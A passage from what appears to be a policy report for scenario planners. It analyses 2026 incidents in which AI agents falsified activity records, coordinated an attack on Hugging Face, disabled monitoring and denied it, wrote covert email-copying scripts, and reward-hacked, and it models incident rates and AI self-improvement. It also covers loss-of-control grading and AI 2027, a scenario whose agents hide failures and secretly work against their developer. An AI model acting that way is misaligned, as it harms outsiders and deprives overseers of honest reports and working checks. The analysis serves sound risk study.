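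The agents can also add false entries to records, and METR found such entries in about 7% of the records it examined. All the examples it noticed were small-scale trials, but it could not rule out more extensive, undetected tampering.

Observers can make the opposite mistake and blame AI for ordinary faults. In November, after disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence had caused them. IBTimes UK reports more mundane explanations: a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

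### Finding the cause

The cause of an incident determines which precautions would prevent the next one. If agents misbehave because their tasks are impossible, operators can check tasks more carefully. But if training has taught agents to cheat, better tasks remove one trigger without removing the tendency to cheat.

The July incidents offer some support for both explanations. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually working on impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

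In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation, and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. According to Financiarul's summary, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that when a scoring program does not detect cheating, it rewards the cheat, and training makes the same behaviour more likely. The hospital data case shows how this could happen, because the AI model that checked the agent's work marked some of the answers correct and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

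Bengio's account fits the training experiments, but it remains a hypothesis about the Hugging Face attack. The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release publicly, from training runs it began in May and June. METR could not query this model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said in late July, before its own work at OpenAI began, that a full investigation would need to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months.

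Most public reports offer far less. The security company Manifold Security examined 59 incidents and found that only 24% of disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already listed what investigators need, including activity logs, access to the system and details of the tools the agent used.

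Even the developer may not know what caused an unintended behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may stem from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

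These explanations lead to different planning scenarios. If agents misbehave mainly when they cannot complete their tasks, a hospital with an unachievable waiting-time target is at greater risk than one with a realistic target. If the cause is training, every hospital that uses the same model could have the problem in the same week, and they could not rely on each other for help.

### How often it happens

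AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Chance could have produced a somewhat higher or lower count, and a standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.082), n is the number of runs (122), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 9.5% plus or minus 5.0 percentage points, or roughly 4.5% to 14.4%.

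The overall rate depends heavily on which models AISI tested most. All 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two by GPT-5.6 Sol occurred in a single run. That gives the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
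| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, it might have reported a rate of about one run in five. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence of safety, since a true rate of several per cent could still produce 44 runs without an incident.

These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

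Every version of the 8.2% figure comes from testing under conditions unlike ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and given the agents open access to the internet. The task was hacking, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The public cannot buy the models in this configuration. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

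A much lower rate could still matter. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 caused a serious incident, there would be ten a day. A planner therefore needs to estimate how much work agents will do as well as how often they will misbehave.

The participation rate in the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, or 58%. Among the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5% took part. These rates suggest that most agents never got involved, but that nearly all of those already in contact with the group joined. Because the agents influenced each other, the attack is also closer to one large event than to 700 independent decisions.

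Definitions matter just as much. METR classified at least 20% of the agents in its data as clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Surveys have a similar weakness. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. That figure combines confirmed and suspected actions and doesn't show how many tasks the agents had carried out.

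### The charge of over-reading

A year before AISI's incident, twelve of its researchers warned against reading too much into evidence of this kind. Summerfield and colleagues reviewed research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, and compared that research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of real language. Excitement about this work collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

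Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the research on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker hired online into solving a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing for the model.

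Their most damaging example concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning to governments, but any model that follows instructions would be expected to do the same. Similarly, a model that hesitates between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down may only be responding to contradictory instructions, which would worry nobody if the choice were trivial.

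Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they praise some of the research. They also consider the reply that a single example is enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. They compare relying on one example to judging a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One wrong call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of them can show which.

For scenario planning, the reply is stronger than they allow. A scenario only has to be possible, so one well-documented case can justify including a behaviour in it. But one case cannot establish how likely the scenario is or how much money to spend on preventing it, and they are right to demand replication and control conditions for those questions.

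Part of the critique does not apply to the 2026 incidents. The targets were real people and organisations, and nobody had told the agents to deceive or attack them. Investigators had records of whole sets of runs, so they could count cases instead of picking out striking ones. AISI said its incident was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

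Both July incidents still arose during hacking tests, and an agent told to break into a simulated system may need only a small step to attack a real one. Two cases from early October are harder to dismiss as products of a contrived setting, because the agents were doing routine software work. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off automatic security alerts, and another removed a monitoring tool and then denied it. Each had treated an ordinary coding instruction as permission. These cases are still anecdotes, because OpenAI's account gives no count of similar tasks that went well.

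The demand for control conditions still largely applies. AISI can compare runs with faulty and sound prompts, but it did not design the evaluation for that purpose. An October experiment has the feature that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The experiment shows that pressure can push agents into attacking real targets, but not what they would do without it.

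The objection to words such as "deceive" also still partly holds. Summerfield and colleagues reserve "deception" for cases in which a system misleads others while keeping an accurate picture of the facts. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed they were part of a fictional test. The agents' written reasoning is helpful but inconclusive, because it may reflect only part of what produces their actions.

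None of this evidence establishes the kind of scheming described in the British Take-Off scenario, where AI has hidden, lasting goals of resisting human control. The agents in July were trying to complete the tasks their operators had given them, or at least to get the score. They did so in harmful ways and sometimes concealed what they were doing, but neither investigation found a separate long-term goal.

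### Projecting onto more capable systems

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a projection from the Hugging Face incident in September. He wrote that a more capable swarm of similar agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast, which IBTimes UK quotes, depends on agents becoming much more capable and developers failing to correct the behaviour in the meantime. Planners can assume both for an exercise but should treat them as separate inputs, because either could be wrong.

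Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. They see no reason to assume the two will grow together. The training experiments support this caution, since changes in training reduced misalignment without making the model less capable.

Harm can increase even if propensity stays the same. Suppose agents attempt ten serious attacks a year and one succeeds. If more capable agents make the same number of attempts but succeed half the time, there will be five successful attacks. AISI's warning about narrow margins makes this a reasonable concern. For example, a more persuasive agent might have convinced the volunteer who refused the malicious code.

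An agent's access is separate from its ability, because people decide how much access to give. An agent that can only propose changes to a hospital timetable can do less damage than one that can make them. A scenario that gives future agents both greater ability and wider access should therefore present the wider access as a human choice. Otherwise, planners may overlook the simplest precaution, which is to withhold access that an agent doesn't need.

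On present evidence, planners can reasonably assume that agents with internet access will sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a task, especially under pressure. They can also assume that many copies of a privately held model could coordinate without permission and that their developer might not notice for days. The main message board appeared on 8 July, and OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July. Assuming that agents have hidden, lasting goals would go much further beyond the evidence.

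None of the three published scenario sets includes a future in which progress is slow but companies lose control of private models. The Hugging Face agents ran on private models, and their attack did not depend on AI having automated AI research. The case for including such a future is now stronger than the case for including one whose danger depends on hidden goals.

### Grading how bad it gets

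Scenario authors often use "loss of control" for anything from a brief malfunction to human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers planners a way to distinguish these outcomes. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost.

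The team graded these scenarios on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. For example, an operator might switch off an agent in seconds while a faulty software update it had released continued to spread.

The two dimensions define three bands. Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. The border between the first two bands is a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure the team adapted from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance.

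| Event | Severity | Persistence | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent buys something without asking | Very low | Very low | Deviation |
| The Hugging Face attack | Low on a national scale | Moderate: the attack lasted days | Probably deviation |
| An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure | High | High: recovery is slow | Bounded |
| Human extinction | Maximum | Permanent | Strict |

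Stix and colleagues discuss every event in the table except the Hugging Face attack, which came later. Its grade here is a judgement based on the limited damage that OpenAI reported. On this grading, even the most alarming incident of 2026 falls below the level at which Apollo's researchers would call an event loss of control, although they accept that some small events may be early signs of worse ones.

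Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. This split reflects what authors have written about and is not evidence of how likely each outcome is. The selection also favoured extinction scenarios, because their cost is unusually easy to calculate. The estimated losses ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so no scenario covered losses between $1.4 billion and $30 billion. An accident of that size could be a national emergency, and a ministry might learn more from preparing for it than from another extinction scenario.

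The team's graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but the team used the same economic estimate for both because few of the scenarios contained much information about persistence. An event that scores high on one therefore automatically scores high on the other. Planners should score them separately because they call for different precautions. Limits on what an agent may do reduce severity, while the ability to disconnect it and work without it reduces persistence.

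Money is also a poor measure for some plans, and Stix and colleagues suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. A health department could grade the faulty scheduling agent by the number of patients who miss urgent treatment and the hours it takes staff to stop further cancellations. A case that harmed hundreds of patients and continued for a week would belong in the department's stress test even if the financial loss were trivial.

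## From AI-assisted research to an assumed rate of self-improvement

A planner who assumes that AI speeds up its own development also needs to assume a rate of improvement. Scenario authors get one either by extending a past trend and making it steeper or by modelling the feedback loop. With both methods, small changes to the inputs can change the result enormously.

### Bending a trend

The OECD's fast scenario bends the trend in the time horizon. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote it, the length of software task that AI could complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. Five years contain about 8.6 periods of seven months, so a steady trend would make the horizon roughly 380 times longer. The team instead assumes that the doubling time falls by 10% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the second takes 6.3 and the third about 5.7. The time needed for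 n doublings is then:

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Sixty months leave room for about 18.5 doublings, which make the horizon some 360,000 times longer.

The team states this rule only in words, and a reader could also take a 10% speed-up to mean dividing each doubling time by 1.1, which gives a factor of about 59,000. The result also depends on the starting rate. According to Globaia, a website that charts METR's data, the horizon had been doubling every 129 days since 2023, based on data up to April 2026. Extending that rate unchanged gives a factor of about 18,000.

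| Assumption | Doublings in five years | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last (Progress Slows) | 4.9 | 29 |
| Every doubling takes 7 months (Progress Continues) | 8.6 | 380 |
| Each doubling takes 3% less time than the last | 9.8 | 870 |
| Every doubling takes 129 days | 14.2 | 18,000 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (Progress Accelerates) | 18.5 | 360,000 |
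| Each doubling takes 30% less time than the last | No limit | Infinite after 23 months |

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how much their dates depend on it. Their fast scenario, set in 2030, would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. These dates fit a target about 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase, above the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But the team stops its extrapolation at one-month tasks because it thinks the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that point. GPT-5 could complete 137-minute tasks half the time, so one month is about 8.3 doublings away. More than half of the assumed doublings therefore come after the point where the team stops trusting the measure.

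Within that range, the acceleration makes a modest difference. AI would reach month-long tasks after 58 months on the steady trend and 41 months on the accelerating one. A ministry preparing for that level of ability would have about a year and a half less to prepare. Almost all of the difference between 380 and 360,000 arises later.

The 10% rule also implies that the horizon becomes infinite 70 months after the start, because the durations of the doublings never add up to more than 70 months, however many there are. Any rule that shortens each interval by a fixed percentage puts a finite limit on the total time, whatever the rule describes. If each bounce of a ball lasted 10% less time than the one before, the ball would bounce infinitely often in a finite time, which no real ball does.

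AI would also run into physical limits. Under the rule, doublings take one month each by the five-year mark, and the hundredth takes about nine minutes, but training a new system from scratch takes months. The infinite horizon comes from assuming that the same percentage applies forever, and there is no evidence for that. A forecast that assumes a trend will accelerate should also state when the acceleration stops.

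### Modelling the loop

A model of the loop at least gives a reason for acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then:

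growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

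growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or r = λ/β is greater than 1. Suppose β is 1. With λ = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. Progress slows in the second case even though AI still does all the research.

The results diverge quickly. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the first doubling of A takes eight months, then after five years A is about 29 times higher with λ = 0.7 and nearly 50 million times higher with λ = 1.2. The second figure is unsuitable for planning because software cannot become more efficient without limit, but it shows why a forecast from this model is of little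 use when estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Although r determines whether growth accelerates, the difference between λ and β determines how fast. A λ of 1.2 is generous, given how often researchers duplicate work. An r of 1.2 could also come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, in which case each doubling would take only 7% less time than the last. The OECD's 10% rule corresponds to a difference of about 0.15 between λ and β if the time horizon grows in step with software efficiency, which is a strong assumption because the two measure different things.

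Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips, from an intelligence explosion, in which AI's capabilities become infinite in a finite time. People often confuse the two. A real acceleration can also be brief, which they call a growth spurt. For example, if training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process free would only halve the total cost.

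*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that follows from it. If developers need many months to train, test and deploy each new model, a strong feedback loop could look weak for most of a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from historical data. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is about 1, which is the threshold.

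The inputs are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues collect studies whose estimates of annual progress in software efficiency range from 1.5 times, for training small models, to 10 times, for the whole process of building a leading model. If research effort tripled each year, those figures would imply r values of about 0.4 and 2.1. The estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things, but a scenario author could cite a published figure to support either a slowdown or a take-off.

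Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reached a similar result when they estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They gave a good deal of probability to values above 1, but their ranges also included values below 1. They warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

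The research group Forethought is more willing to draw a conclusion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for limits on how efficient software can become and guess that there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

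These probabilities are self-described guesses about a world in which AI has already automated AI research. A planner can still use them more safely than a doubling time that shrinks forever, because they describe a burst of progress of limited size.

Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu has also worked with Ho on the same type of estimate, and Whitfill is an author of both the Epoch AI article and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Several of these groups are effectively using the same small body of data.

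### The dispute over computing power

The model so far assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency when the number of chips is fixed. Critics doubt this because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking.

Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with six for people to design and program it and four to run it. If AI did the design and programming instantly, the laboratory could complete experiments 2.5 times as fast. Even a perfect AI researcher would still have to wait four days for each result, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law.

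Eth and Davidson reply that the four days can shrink too. They note that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that trend holds, the same chips could run more experiments each month, and the loop could continue.

The two sides disagree about whether better software increases the number of experiments as well as research labour. The model can include this difference by treating research effort as the product of research labour to the power a and experiments to the power 1 − a. If better software multiplies the labour but leaves the number of experiments fixed, growth accelerates only when a × r exceeds 1. With a = 0.5, r would have to exceed 2, so the earlier case of λ = 1.2 and β = 1 would lead to a slowdown, with each doubling taking about 32% longer than the last. But if better software reduces the resources each experiment needs at the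 same rate as it multiplies labour, the threshold returns to r = 1.

So a lot depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the initial training of models improved about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. This suggests that some improvements help only developers with a lot of computing power. If so, experiments would have to grow along with the leading models, and cheaper experiments would not free up many chips. In an extreme version of this model, better algorithms stop helping until the developer gets more computing power for training.

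There is little direct evidence on how easily AI developers can replace computing power with labour. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this using changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. This shows that experiments matter to OpenAI, but not how well it would cope with fewer of them.

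The best test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of the human labour. An even cheaper option would be for developers to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. The answers would be subjective, but if managers expected little extra progress from doubling the staff alone, that would count against a self-improvement loop based only on software.

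In practice, the number of chips is not fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which developers can spend on more chips. A shortage of computing power could therefore stop a loop that depends only on software without stopping a slower one that includes the wider economy. Scenario authors should specify which loop they mean, because a war that cuts off chip supplies would end the slower loop but might not stop the software-only one.

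### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply r by the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model and by the extra capability that comes from better software. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. If r is 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or about 15% more effort per point.

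The estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, roughly half of what the loop needs. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

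The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Such surveys are a weak basis for a scenario. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, notes that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

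An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would have met the 15% threshold over those nine. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so their result gives little reassurance about next year's models.

They also suggest a second estimate of the gain, based on how much developers spend on running AI for research. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computing time suggest multiplying this spending's share of the research budget by between 0.15 and 0.3. A developer would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold with the higher multiplier, and even the entire budget would fall just short with the lower one.

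No developer publishes this share, but OpenAI has released a related figure. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which agent spending for the median researcher rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. METR has valued similar work at $150 an hour, which makes $600 half the cost of an eight-hour day. The share of OpenAI's whole research budget would be smaller, because that budget also covers experiments. This method also puts the loop below the threshold, but spending is rising so fast that the conclusion could soon be out of date.

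METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The two authors cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result does not contradict Forethought, whose model describes what would happen once AI had automated the research. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself while people do half the work could become strong enough once they do none.

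### What the developers report

Anthropic has the most detailed measure of how much research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

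Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records, including Slack messages, and they measure who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude reduced that time to zero while nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

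Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is another self-report, but it is closer to what a planner needs because it concerns speed, which doesn't necessarily double when a company uses AI for a quarter of its research.

A newer investigation suggests that the pace may since have increased, at least for some abilities. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic using internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. Because this account is second-hand, planners would need to check METR's baseline before using the number. METR is independent of Anthropic but relied on the company for access and data.

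The two findings need not conflict. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate first, because computers can more easily check the results. Doubling the pace on well-specified tasks might make little difference to a hospital, where the hard part is often deciding what the task is. A faster pace would not prove that AI had caused the speedup, because Anthropic has also been adding staff and computing power.

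Anthropic's figures also bear on whether automation leaves safety research behind. During one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. If these shares are typical, automation at Anthropic has not favoured capability research over safety research. This is weak evidence about automation in general, because the figures cover one week at one company and were measured by that company. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same shares as going to safety monitoring, a narrower category than safety work.

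In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described how AI is speeding up work inside the company. Its main claim was that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as an AI system that can complete clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is closer to assistance than to automation, because people still decide what needs doing.

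OpenAI also published a figure for how much work its researchers give to agents, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. The same problem affects OpenAI's claim, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but computing power is an input to research. If inputs grow much faster than software improves, r is lower than the historical figures imply.

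Developers have reason to exaggerate, because rapid automation impresses investors, and reason to be cautious, because it also invites regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning at about the same time, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

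### Measurements from outside

Outsiders can test what AI contributes to a research problem when the problem is public. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that a further 1% gain took people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the record version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 of computing power, and they made only small contributions.

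This evidence does not depend on a developer's account of its own progress, but the test was difficult because contestants had already found most of the easy improvements. Agents might do better on code that had been optimised less thoroughly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit. Progress would jump when a developer first used the robot, then slow again once the low branches were bare. A better robot could reach higher branches, so a scenario needs to compare how quickly agents improve with how quickly they use up the improvements within their reach.

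Public benchmarks give a more favourable impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and says that measuring the speed-up requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

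That leaves planners dependent on the companies for data. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the available evidence as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Three figures would help most: how fast software efficiency is growing inside each company; how the research budget divides between people, experiments and running AI; and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues list all three among the data that companies could feasibly publish.

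### Choosing a rate for a scenario

Present evidence supports a planning assumption that AI makes some kinds of AI research noticeably faster, perhaps twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It does not show that the loop already sustains itself. A scenario with sustained acceleration is still reasonable, because estimates of r include values above 1 and the loop appears to be getting stronger.

Published forecasts don't give a single probability for rapid self-improvement. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of general forecasting, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern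 different events, and a successor built by AI might not arrive any faster than one built by people.

Planners can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a burst with a stated size and end, such as three years of progress in one year followed by a return to the old pace. The regulator that tests every medical AI model for three months could then see how much progress developers would make during each test, which would be six months' worth at twice the old pace and nine months' worth at three times.

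## Detailed storylines, role-played exercises and their effect on judgement

After choosing a rate of AI self-improvement, a planner still has to decide what would happen and when. Sets of contrasting scenarios usually leave these details open. Some groups instead write a single storyline with dates, numbers and specific decisions, or ask people to role-play a crisis. Both methods expose practical problems that broad scenarios miss, but they can also make one future seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

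### The storyline of *AI 2027*

The best-known storyline, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds a series of AI agents to speed up its own research. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose group is called the AI Futures Project.

The storyline tracks self-improvement with a "progress multiplier", which compares the speed of research on algorithms with its speed without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain does in one week the research that would take a week and a half without AI.

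| Date in the storyline | Leading system | Progress multiplier | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Flatters researchers and hides some failures in rigged tests |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Honest only where training can check its claims |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | As in March |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | As in March |
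| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Works against its developer in secret |

The multiplier grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March 2027, the copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research becomes only four times faster, because experiments still need chips and extra programming brings diminishing returns. This is a middle position in the dispute over computing power, because more AI labour speeds up research a great deal, but much less than proportionally.

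In the storyline, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. Computing power grows at its usual pace, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in June makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes more than nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress between January and September 2027. Two-thirds of that progress comes in August and September, when the multipliers are furthest from anything researchers have measured. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that events from 2027 onwards could plausibly move about five times slower or faster.

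They expect the acceleration to run into limits. In one of their examples, a multiplier of 100 halves the cost of training a given model every few days, but progress levels off after five to ten halvings.

### Where misalignment enters

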